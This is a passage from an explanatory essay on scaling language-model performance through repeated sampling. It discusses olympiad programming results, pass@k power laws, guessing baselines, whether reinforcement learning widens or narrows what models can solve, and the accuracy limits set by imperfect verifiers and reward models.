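A system can also use the judge's verdicts to improve its next programs. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this with a much smaller NVIDIA model, which uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for each token. For each subtask, the model wrote 40 programs per round for up to 50 rounds, or at most 2,000 programs. Before every round, it received its earlier submissions, the judge's verdicts on them, and ideas from other subtasks of the same problem that had gone well. It scored 439.28 at IOI 2025, one point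 above the gold threshold. The paper reports that it could reach 507.66 with 5,000 programs per subtask.

Working in rounds combines parallel and serial computation. It is closer to what a contestant does after a failed submission than drawing 2,000 independent samples is. But it also makes the judge's help harder to separate from the model's own ability, because each verdict can influence every later program.

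Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, give enough intermediate scores to separate them roughly. Their method, GenCorrect, generates 200 programs per problem in each round, submits ten that differ from one another, and shows the model the resulting scores before the next round. With their larger model, Ultra-CC, the average scores on the IOI 2025 problems were:

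- 304 for a single program per problem
- 344 for ten submissions chosen from 200 programs
- 502 after five such rounds, with 50 submissions in all
- 505 for 200 programs from the model with every one submitted

The first ten submissions recovered only about 40 points of the 201-point gap between one program and the best of 200, so the selection was weak. Four more rounds, with feedback from the verdicts, added 158 points. But those rounds also used 800 more programs and 40 more submissions, and Ficek and colleagues did not test the same numbers without feedback. The 158 points are therefore an upper limit on what the feedback contributed.

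The NVIDIA team used a version of this system during IOI 2026, before the problems became public. It scored 535.4, and the gold cutoff was 361.12. The best human, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). The run was unofficial and the olympiad did not supervise it, but the system had the same time as the students, the same limit of 50 submissions per problem, and no internet access. In five later runs of the standard method, scores ranged from 495, just below Xu's score, to 545.8.

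The live run was limited to 1,800 programs per problem and up to 760 of NVIDIA's advanced AI chips. GenCluster wrote far more programs, but with a smaller model. Ficek and colleagues present the result as a comparison under equal time and submission limits, not equal resources. In preparing for the run, they stored the model's numbers less precisely, which made it 3.7 times faster but lowered its single-program score on the IOI 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%. They accepted a lower success rate per attempt so that the model could make more attempts. That was probably sensible for winning the contest, but it makes the contest score a poor measure of how well the original model programs.

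### Hidden budgets and single attempts

Other leading results come with much less information. OpenAI's system ranked sixth against the 330 human contestants at IOI 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* reports that it combined several general-purpose models, but Samadi and colleagues note that OpenAI disclosed neither the method nor the compute. In 2026 an OpenAI system solved all five problems at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, where no human solved more than three. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that the system was a model with "a small harness to scale compute at test time". It solved one problem only after about three hours and several failed attempts. Without the number of samples, we cannot tell how much of this performance came from the model and how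 much from the harness.

A test of single attempts is more informative. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a ranking last updated in November 2026, covers three years of olympiad problems. Each model works alone in a programming environment, where it can compile its code and run any tests it writes. It submits one final program per problem and gets no feedback from the judge. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 100% at about $5 per problem, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at about $7. Both models solved the 2026 problems, which appeared after their training, so they could not have memorized the solutions.

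These scores are about as strong as any test evidence can be that the newest models are competent at olympiad programming, because nobody selects the answer for them and a correct solution is far too long to guess. GPT-6 Astra used almost a million tokens per problem and Gemini 4 Argon more than eight million, so some of the exploration that once took place across thousands of separate samples may now happen within one long attempt. Even so, GenCluster used about 2.4 billion tokens per problem, roughly 2,500 times as many as GPT-6 Astra, and scored 74%.

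### Did 10,000 submissions forecast the next model?

On the IOI 2024 problems, o1-ioi scored 213 with 50 submissions and 362 with 10,000. Its successor, o3, scored 396 with 50 submissions, which is much closer to 362 than to 213. This one case suggests that what a model can do with 10,000 submissions, its successor may soon do with 50.

Such a rule is also plausible because reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat what worked. In the version that Ficek and colleagues used, the model learns from a problem only if some of its attempts succeed and others fail. Further training can therefore build on a single success in 1,000 tries, but it has nothing to reward if the model never solves the problem. On this view, a score from massive sampling roughly indicates what the model could learn next.

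But two similar totals are weak evidence, because they don't show that o3 solved the same subtasks that o1-ioi had solved somewhere in its pool. Since o3 scored 33 points more, it must have earned some points that o1-ioi missed in 10,000 submissions, so the earlier score was not an upper limit. Scores on programming tests were also rising quickly, so a forecaster who had never seen o1-ioi's 362 and expected the next model to be a lot better might have predicted o3's score equally well.

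Other cases fit the rule badly. Without a submission limit, AlphaCode outperformed about half of the competitors, while its successor outperformed about 85% and still submitted ten programs per problem. The comparison is loose because penalties for wrong submissions lowered AlphaCode's ranking and the two systems faced different contests. But nobody could have predicted the size of the improvement from AlphaCode's unlimited score.

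Ficek and colleagues also trained a smaller model, but reinforcing the model's own successes, the mechanism behind the rule, accounted for little of its gain. Before training, the model scored 130 on the IOI 2025 problems with one program and 272 with the best of 200. After training, it scored 291 with one. Nearly all of the improvement came from imitating 1.2 million solutions written by a stronger model. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to the original model, its score rose only from 130 to about 149 in 30 steps, though longer training might have closed more of the gap to 272.

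The score of 362 was good evidence that gold-medal programs were within o1-ioi's range, and a reasonable warning that a later system might produce them more reliably. It could not show when or how that would happen. To test the rule that large-budget scores forecast ability, researchers would need the success rates of an older and a newer model on each problem. If the rule holds, the newer model should improve most on problems that the older one solved once in thousands of tries, and much less on those it never solved.

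## Ten thousand tries from a small model

DeepMind had AlphaCode write up to a million programs per problem to do well in contests. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, studied what repeated sampling does for ordinary models, some of them very small. They measured coverage, the share of a test's problems that at least one of k samples solves, which equals pass@k averaged over the test. Some of the smallest models gained no more from extra tries than a guesser would.

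### How coverage grows

The researchers used five tests. GSM8K and MATH consist of word problems, the first at grade-school level and the second harder. MiniF2F asks for formal proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. CodeContests contains competitive programming problems, and SWE-bench Lite contains real bug reports from software projects. On the first four, the researchers drew 10,000 samples per problem from two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They also ran smaller models on MATH and CodeContests. Some of the gains were enormous:

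| Model | Test | One sample | Many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 samples) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 samples) |
| All eight Pythia models | CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000 samples) |

The SWE-bench Lite result of 56% attracted the most attention, because the best system at the time fixed 43% of the bugs with a single attempt. Repeated sampling could also cost less. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, fixed 26.7% for $51. As with Codex, though, the 56% relies on the grading tests to pick out the working fix.

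Brown and colleagues found that a simple formula, an exponentiated power law, describes most of the coverage curves:

coverage ≈ exp(−a × k^(−b))

The positive numbers a and b are fitted to each model and test. With one sample the formula gives exp(−a), so a sets the starting score, and b sets how fast coverage improves with more samples. A curve of this form through Pythia-160M's two scores on MATH would pass through about 4% at 10 samples, 16% at 100 and 36% at 1,000. The formula fits less closely than the scaling laws that describe training, and it fit poorly for the smaller Llama model on MiniF2F.

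Within a family of models, the curves for one test had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in their position along the budget axis. A better model therefore needs fewer samples by a roughly constant factor. If it needs 10 samples to match another model's 100, it needs about 100 to match the other's 1,000.

Coverage doesn't measure whether a correct answer can be picked out from the samples. A proof checker can identify a correct formal proof, but word problems have no such checker, so the researchers tried taking the most common answer (voting), taking the answer rated highest by a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and combining the two. As the number of samples grew from 100 to 10,000, the smaller Llama model's coverage on MATH rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the accuracy of the best selection method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Voting stalls because it misses correct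 answers that are rare, as does AlphaCode's rule of starting with the largest cluster.

### Why the curve is a power law

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noticed that these curves rise more slowly than one would expect from the math for a single problem. If each try at a problem has a 1% chance of success, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially, to 37% after 100 tries and 0.004% after 1,000. But across a whole test, the share of unsolved problems shrinks only as a power of the number of tries.

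This happens because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a test's problems have success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. Averaging (1 − p)^k, the chance that all k tries fail, over that range gives an unsolved share of 1/(k + 1), so 9 tries leave 10% of the problems unsolved, 99 leave 1% and 999 leave 0.1%. Each problem's chance of remaining unsolved falls exponentially, but the easier problems are soon solved, and further progress depends on those with tiny success rates.

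More generally, if the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) when p is small, the unsolved share shrinks in proportion to k^(−b) when k is large. The even spread is the case b = 1. A smaller b means more problems have success rates close to zero. With b = 0.3, ten times as many tries only halve the unsolved share. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, conversely, a power law over the whole test implies this kind of concentration near zero under mild conditions. The data from Brown and colleagues fit this account. For the Pythia models on 128 MATH problems, each problem followed an exponential curve, while the average followed a power law.

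A smooth coverage law is therefore no sign that a model gets better ideas as the budget grows. Its chance of success on each try stays the same throughout. The shape of the curve depends on how many problems of each difficulty the test contains, and two tests with the same single-try score can have very different curves:

| Success rates of the problems | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
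| 0.25 on every problem | 25% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 on half the problems, 0 on the rest | 25% | 50% | 50% |

The first pattern scores higher with a large budget, but a user who gets one try does equally well with either, and a user who needs dependable answers might prefer the second. In *Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) suggest reporting the share of problems a model solves in at least a chosen proportion of its tries. When that threshold rises from 20% to 30%, the first pattern goes from covering every problem to covering none, while the second still covers half. They show that pass@k is a weighted average of these shares, and that as k grows, nearly all the weight moves to thresholds close to zero.

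### How much of the gain is guessing

On MATH, a solution passes if its final answer is right, whatever the reasoning. *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2025) compares repeated sampling with a baseline that ignores the problem and always submits the k most frequent answers in the MATH training set. On the 128 problems that Brown and colleagues had used, this baseline beat all the Pythia models. With 1,000 guesses, it covered 73% of the problems, more than Pythia-160M did with 10,000 samples.

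The larger Llama model did beat the list, with 97% coverage at 1,000 samples. But when Yona and colleagues combined just ten samples from the model with 990 answers from the list, they still reached 91%. Those ten samples thus provided 18 of the 24 points by which the model beat guessing from the list alone. The comparison slightly favors the list, which never repeats an answer, as models often do. Still, it suggests that the model produced most of what it could work out within its first few tries.

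The written reasoning supports the same conclusion. Yona and colleagues read ten solutions in which Pythia-12B, the largest Pythia model, reached the right answer, and found faulty reasoning in nine. In one, the model derived 10 = 4x and concluded that x = 5, which happened to be the right answer. Stronger models on easier problems do much better. Brown and colleagues graded 105 solutions in which the smaller Llama model had answered GSM8K problems correctly, and found valid reasoning in over 90%. Even on problems the model rarely solved, only one of 15 solutions had faulty reasoning, and three others came from a problem whose answer key was wrong.

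Guessing undermines large-budget scores on any test with short answers from a small pool. That includes much of the mathematics used to test language models, and many factual questions. On one set of factual questions, Yona and colleagues found that guessing from the list beat even much stronger models, given enough tries. Dragoi and colleagues give an extreme case, a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. A 7-billion-parameter model solved all of them with 8,192 samples, but someone guessing at random among the 30 answers would be right at least once on 97% of the problems after 100 tries.

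Programs and formal proofs are harder to guess, because a correct one for one problem is almost never correct for another, so a list of common answers is useless. For example, with the same 10,000 tries, the Pythia models made large gains on MATH but solved nothing on CodeContests. Gemma-2B's 7.1% on CodeContests is therefore better evidence of some programming ability than Pythia-160M's 57% on MATH is of mathematical ability. Unit tests can still accept wrong programs, but a guesser would have to produce a nearly correct program first.

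### Does training only sharpen what is there?

Results from large numbers of tries also became the main evidence in a dispute about reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This training usually raises a model's single-try score a great deal. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave many tries to both trained models and their base models, the versions from before this training. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries. The same crossover appeared in programming and in problems with images.

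Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model produce its good solutions more often but gives it no new ones. They found that the base model could solve almost all the problems that the trained model could. On two competition problems, the base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it could have written them. By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, raised the whole curve.

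Sharpening has a plausible mechanism. This kind of training learns only from the model's own attempts, so unless something else supplies new solutions, it mainly reweights the ones the model already has, as *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues. If reweighting is all it does, the base model's score at very large k is a ceiling on what the training can achieve. That would also support the idea that o1-ioi's score with 10,000 submissions forecast o3's score with 50, since training would be making rare successes common.

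A crossover can only happen if training raises the success rate on some problems and lowers it on others. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* that on any single problem, a higher success rate improves the chance of at least one success, however many tries are allowed. Suppose a base model has a success rate of 0.25 on every problem, and training raises this to 0.6 on half of them and lowers it to zero on the rest. The single-try score rises from 25% to 30%, while pass@10 falls from 94% to 50%. So the dispute is partly about which problems a model stops solving after training, and whether the base model could really solve them.

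### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

If a base model reaches some of its answers by luck, losing them does not make it less able. To check for luck, Yue and colleagues examined solutions to the hardest problems by hand. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems it solved less than 5% of the time. On AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, it had at least one sound solution for five of six such problems, excluding one unclear case.

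In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked far more solutions by using another AI model to judge the reasoning. On final answers alone, the base model caught up with the trained one, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also had to be right, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every budget up to 1,024 samples. The gap was especially clear on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended.

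AIME is unusually vulnerable to guessing because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. With 1,024 random guesses per problem, someone would get about 64% of the problems right, so base models' high scores there at large k are unsurprising. The AI judge could make mistakes, though Wen and colleagues had it check each solution several times, and they read some of its hardest decisions themselves. On other tests, the training made less difference. The base model could already solve most problems on two of them within a few tries, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement.

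These checks weaken the evidence from competition mathematics, but they don't explain the crossovers in programming, where a guess almost never passes the tests. Reliability thresholds don't settle the matter either. Dragoi and colleagues tested models on problems that differed from the training problems. A base model succeeded at least 80% of the time on only 1.1% of them, compared with 12% for a version trained with a common reinforcement learning method. This is good evidence that the trained model is more dependable, but Yue and colleagues never disputed that.

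### Longer training and unfamiliar tasks

A trained model that solves problems its base model practically never solves would be a better challenge to the sharpening account. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for such a model using puzzles based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game about building factories that sort robots. They invented a new programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters failed all 128 tries at each problem.

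Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because there were no successes to reward. The researchers began by giving partial credit for each test a program passed, but this raised the share of fully correct programs only slightly, to less than 1%. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate barely changed for about 450 training steps, then rose sharply. The final model solved all the test puzzles in the family.

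Failing 128 times doesn't prove that the original chance of success was zero, and a much larger sampling budget might have produced a correct program. Partial credit also gave the model information that a pass-or-fail score would not. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a base model's score at k = 128 limits what training can teach. It also shows why a safety evaluator shouldn't treat zero successes in 128 tries as proof that a capability is out of reach.

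*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Early in training, the model mostly samples options it already favors, so those get the reward and become more likely, while a rare but better option is hardly ever sampled. Once the favored options have little room to become more likely, the better option can start to gain on them if it happens to be sampled. On this account, training narrows coverage at first but can widen it if continued long enough. The argument rests mainly on a simplified mathematical model of single choices, so it shows how coverage could widen but not that it usually does.

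The kind of task matters as well as the length of training. In controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning produced real gains at k = 128 only when the model had seen little of the task before and the training problems were slightly beyond what it could already do. Mathematics and programming are among the most heavily covered subjects in models' original training data, so reinforcement learning may have the least to add there. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a crossover in the opposite direction on one category of tool-use tasks. The base agent was slightly ahead with one try, but the trained agent was four points ahead with 64.

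### How real are the crossovers?

In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, the statistician Chen Yang (2026) asked whether the curves really cross. Estimates at neighboring values of k come from the same samples, so a chance error at one budget tends to appear at the next, and noise can look like a convincing crossing on a chart. Yang tested nine public trained models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence, under the usual limits on answer length. Only one showed a statistically supported crossover, and it was no longer statistically supported after a correction for testing several models.

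Length limits were another source of error. Base models often write longer answers than trained ones, and a cut-off answer counts as wrong. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit in 31% of its attempts, and its trained version in 12%. Changing only this limit could make a crossover appear or disappear.

To get a cleaner comparison, Yang used 1,060 competition problems that were not in the test models' known training sets and allowed about 32,000 tokens per answer. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters showed real but small crossovers. One was 7.6 points ahead of its base model with one try and 2.0 points behind with 128. The other, ProRL, had gone through prolonged training, which is supposed to prevent this, but still went from 11.4 points ahead to 2.1 behind. For two models with 7 billion parameters, the results did not support a loss. In a separate experiment,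 Yang trained a small model in four ways and tested each version with up to 4,096 tries on 3,000 new problems. All four fell behind the base model at around 200 tries and stayed behind.

So crossovers do happen, but sharpening alone doesn't explain the results on individual problems. If training only magnified existing strengths, two problems with the same success rate beforehand should have similar rates afterwards. Yang found two AIME problems that the base model had solved in exactly 14 of 128 tries. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. Hard problems improved on average, and the loss at large k came from the 2% to 3% of problems on which the trained model kept repeating one wrong answer. It usually failed to recover even when Yang had it continue from a correct solution's first tokens, up to 4,096 of them.

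A falling score at large k can therefore hide real learning. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training and found that the model became able to solve some within 256 tries but lost the ability to solve others, which increasingly canceled out the gain. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised the score at k = 256 above the base model's.

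The crossover also occurs outside reinforcement learning. Ge and colleagues studied a form of distillation in which the student model writes its own answers and a stronger teacher corrects its choice of each token. In mathematics, the student did better than before training with one try but worse with the most tries in 10 of 16 combinations of teacher and test, and in 12 of 16 with different training data. Programming and factual questions showed no such reversals. Factual questions also have short answers, so guessing alone can't explain this pattern. The result weakens the clean contrast that Yue and colleagues drew between reinforcement learning and distillation.

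Yang's data also partly test whether a rare success predicts later ability. Among problems that a base model solved only once in 128 or 256 tries and that the trained model could still solve, the success rate rose by a median factor of two to seven, depending on the model. A problem solved once in 128 tries would then need about 18 to 64 tries on average. For these small models, a rare success was a fair sign that training would help, but one round of training usually left the model far from solving the problem reliably on the first try, and sometimes left it unable to solve the problem at all.

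## Choosing among samples with an imperfect checker

A correct answer among the samples is useful only if the system can pick it out, and most verifiers make mistakes. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts is a false positive. Drawing more samples gives a system more chances to find a correct answer, but also more chances to find a false positive.

### Programs that pass the tests and are still wrong

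Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how much this matters in programming. They used HumanEval, the 164 Python problems OpenAI used to test Codex, and MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks. Both come with unit tests that miss many mistakes, but other researchers had written much fuller tests for the same problems. Stroebl and colleagues drew at least 200 samples per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem from each model. They then ran the fuller tests on the programs that passed the ordinary ones, and counted the programs that failed as false positives.

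The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. If a weak model keeps trying until a program passes the ordinary tests, its accuracy can't exceed the share of its accepted programs that are correct. A stronger model whose first-try accuracy is above that share will stay ahead no matter how many samples the weak model draws. For this reason, some of the models could not match the first-try accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

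Most of the difference came from problems whose tests were poor. One accepted program, meant to return the positive numbers in a list, wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers. The ordinary tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers. Other accepted programs failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs. False positives also tended to be worse code in other ways, such as not following the instructions for naming variables.

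The models in this study are old. The strongest was GPT-4o, and many were much weaker, so the error rates are a poor guide to current systems. But the limit follows from arithmetic and applies to any model.

### Where the ceiling comes from

As before, p is the chance that a single sample is right. Two rates describe the verifier. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that it accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A sample is both right and accepted with probability p × TPR, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p) × FPR. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore:

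ceiling = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

More samples make it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but they don't change the chance that an accepted answer is right.

Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If a model with p = 0.01 writes 10,000 answers, 100 are right and 9,900 are wrong. The verifier accepts all 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones, so only about half of the accepted answers are right. If the model had p = 0.5, the verifier would accept 5,000 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so about 99% would be right. The table shows the ceiling for other cases, again with a verifier that accepts every right answer.

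| Chance that one sample is right | FPR 10% | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 52.6% | 91.7% | 99.1% |
| 0.01 | 9.2% | 50.3% | 91.0% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.1% |

The last row describes the model from the introduction that succeeds once in 10,000 tries. A checker with a false positive rate of 1% would accept about 100 of its wrong programs for every right one.

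Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, works out how fast a system approaches the ceiling. If s is the chance that the verifier accepts a given sample, then after N tries the system hands in a right answer with probability:

ceiling × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

For the model with p = 0.01 and the verifier with a 1% false positive rate, this gives a success rate of 44% after 100 tries and 50% after 1,000. Pass@k for the same model is 63% at 100 tries and over 99.9% at 1,000. False positives can lower the success rate by at most the number of tries times the false positive rate, so a flawed verifier does little harm when there are only a few tries.

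An evaluator who grades with the same tests that select the answer will not see the ceiling. After 230 tries, the model with p = 0.01 would have an accepted program 99% of the time and so score 99%, although only half of those programs would be correct. Stroebl and colleagues detected the problem only because they graded with fuller tests. The official tests in competitive programming can have the same weakness. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a program that passed all of a benchmark's tests but failed on an input that an AI verifier generated.

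### When to stop trying

A wrong answer that looks right can be worse than no answer, since someone may use the faulty program. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave one point for a right answer, subtracted a penalty for a wrong answer that passed the checker, and gave nothing if no sample passed. Even though they treated computation as free, the best number of tries was often below ten. With a penalty of four points, it was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they examined. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all. When the penalty was low, the best number was much higher for some models, and the researchers did not measure what the penalty would be in real use.

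Later tries are worse than earlier ones, even though the samples are independent, because each rejection makes it more likely that the problem is hard for the model. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified calculation based on Llama 3.1 8B, in which 58% of problems are easy and the model solves them 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and it solves them 13% of the time. The verifier accepts every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones.

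After one rejection, the chance that the problem is easy falls from 58% to 17%, and after two it falls to 3%. A third try has a 15% chance of yielding a right answer that the checker accepts and a 21% chance of yielding a wrong one that it accepts. If accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the system should stop after two tries.

### Newer models and tests

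Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found a similar pattern in mathematics with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. Their verifier compared the final answer with an answer key. Three mathematicians with PhDs then judged 100 accepted solutions from each of three groups of problems, without knowing which group each came from. They found 28% false positives when the first accepted answer appeared within two tries, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. Many of these solutions presumably had the right final answer but faulty reasoning, so the figures would be lower for a user who needs only the answer. Two AI judges missed many of the errors, finding only 24% and 13% false positives in the last group.

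Iyengar reanalyzed the programs that Stroebl and colleagues had collected and measured the false positive rate, the share of wrong programs that pass. It rose with the model's strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication, and it seems to contradict the original result, but Stroebl and colleagues reported a different quantity, the share of passing programs that are wrong.

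Both results can be true because a strong model makes far fewer mistakes, though the ones it makes are probably subtler and so harder for simple tests to catch. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, only about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. Evaluators therefore can't measure a verifier's error rate on one model and assume it will hold for the next.

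Verifiers can also be too strict. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports an audit that found 28 defects in the verifiers of a test suite for coding agents. Of these, 24 made the verifiers reject correct work, and only two made them accept incorrect work. Wrongly rejecting answers lowers the score, but a system can usually make up for that with more samples, whereas more samples can't make up for wrongly accepted answers. In one task that seemed to require solving partial differential equations, the three strongest models wrote real solvers, but a minimal program could pass without one. Their code suggested that they could solve such equations, but their scores were not evidence of it.

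### Picking the highest-scoring answer

Many tasks have no tests to pass. A common method for these tasks is best-of-n, in which the system draws n samples and submits the one a scorer ranks highest. The scorer is often a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers.

Choosing the highest score favors answers that the scorer overrates. Suppose the scorer's errors vary as much as the true quality of the answers does, and both follow a bell curve. With 100 samples, the winner's score will be about 3.5 standard deviations of quality above the average, but its true quality will be only about half that far above average, or 1.8. Best-of-n still helps here, though a perfect scorer would have found an answer about 2.5 above average.

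The effect can be worse than this. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, to avoid paying for huge numbers of human judgments. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then used a small model to pick the best of n answers and checked how the large model scored that answer.

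As n grew, the large model's score first rose and then fell. Researchers call this over-optimization. The scores fit a simple formula:

true gain = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection moves the chosen answers from what the model usually writes. The numbers α and β depend on the scorer, and the gain peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed its prediction with up to 60,000. That 60-fold increase raises d only from about 2.4 to 3.2, so the gain may not fall much until the pool is very large. Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better results.

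The true score falls only if the scorer makes larger mistakes on unusual answers. For example, it might give very high scores to a rare kind of bad answer that turns up only in a large pool. Errors like those in the bell-curve example cannot explain the fall, because they make the winner worse than it looks but a higher score still means higher quality on average.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated this kind of experiment with newer models. They used a 70-billion-parameter model as the stand-in for human opinion and trained the scorers on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. They found that the amount of preference data limits the possible gain. This limit rises only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so even ten times as much data raises it only modestly. Once a system reaches the limit, heavier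 selection brings no further improvement and may do harm.

A flawed scorer can do damage earlier if it guides a search. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) used a verifier to score partial solutions and continued only the promising ones. This beat repeated sampling when each method produced one complete solution, but with 32 solutions, one version of the search had about 20% lower coverage than repeated sampling on the MATH problems. In most failures, the verifier had discarded every partial solution that could have led to the right answer. The models were older and had 7 billion parameters, but the risk applies to any search that discards candidates early.

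### Spending more on checking

The ceiling formula treats the verifier's error rates as fixed, but a system can use more computation to check more carefully. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro generate many answers and check them itself. Performance kept improving as they scaled this up, and on popular reasoning tests the model overtook o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. In one prompt, they told the model to go through a proof sentence by sentence, quoting each one before commenting on it. Comparing answers also helped to locate mistakes. Checking became more accurate as the pool of answers grew, which the ceiling formula does not allow for.

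But Zhao and colleagues also found that leading models were very poor at checking answers when simply asked to. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, with one round of checking per answer. Newer reasoning models gained very little from checking their own work. They may already do most of this checking while solving the problem, since 96% of Qwen3's solutions contained phrases such as "let me check," compared with 1% to 2% for two older model families.

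Models were more likely to accept wrong answers that resembled their own, so a model from a different family usually made a better verifier. Checking helped more on mathematics and logic puzzles than on factual questions, where recognizing the right answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

Asking several judges does not always help either. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Replacing one judgment with a majority vote of nine raised the share of right answers accepted from 93% to 96% and of wrong answers accepted from 51% to 53%, and the final success rate hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and the same vote added 4.8 points when choosing among 64 samples.

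Iyengar therefore proposes measuring a model and its verifier on a small set of problems with known answers before deciding how to divide the computation. On new problems, this method came within 0.8 points of the best division, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting. For example, a coding agent given one try fixed 32.5% of software bugs. Discarding the fixes that an AI verifier rated below 50% lowered this to 25.1%, because some of the discarded fixes were correct and the agent had no second try. Strict filtering was worthwhile only when the agent had four or more tries.

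Proof checkers come closest to removing the ceiling. They produce almost no false positives, so more samples can keep raising the number of problems actually solved.

### How much of the score belongs to the checker

If a verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, it is no better than random guessing. The ceiling formula then gives p, the chance of success on a single try, so even unlimited sampling gains nothing. The difference between the two acceptance rates is called Youden's index. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a system samples until the verifier accepts something, its shortfall from the best achievable result shrinks in proportion to this index.

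Any gain over a system's single-try score therefore depends on the verifier, and this gain makes up a larger share of the final score when the model is weaker. With p = 0.01 and a verifier that wrongly accepts 1% of wrong answers, unlimited sampling raises success from 1% to about 50%. Cutting the verifier's error rate to 0.1% raises success to 91% with the same model. With p = 0.5, the same improvement in the verifier adds less than one percentage point. The model is still essential, because a verifier cannot select a right answer that the model never writes.

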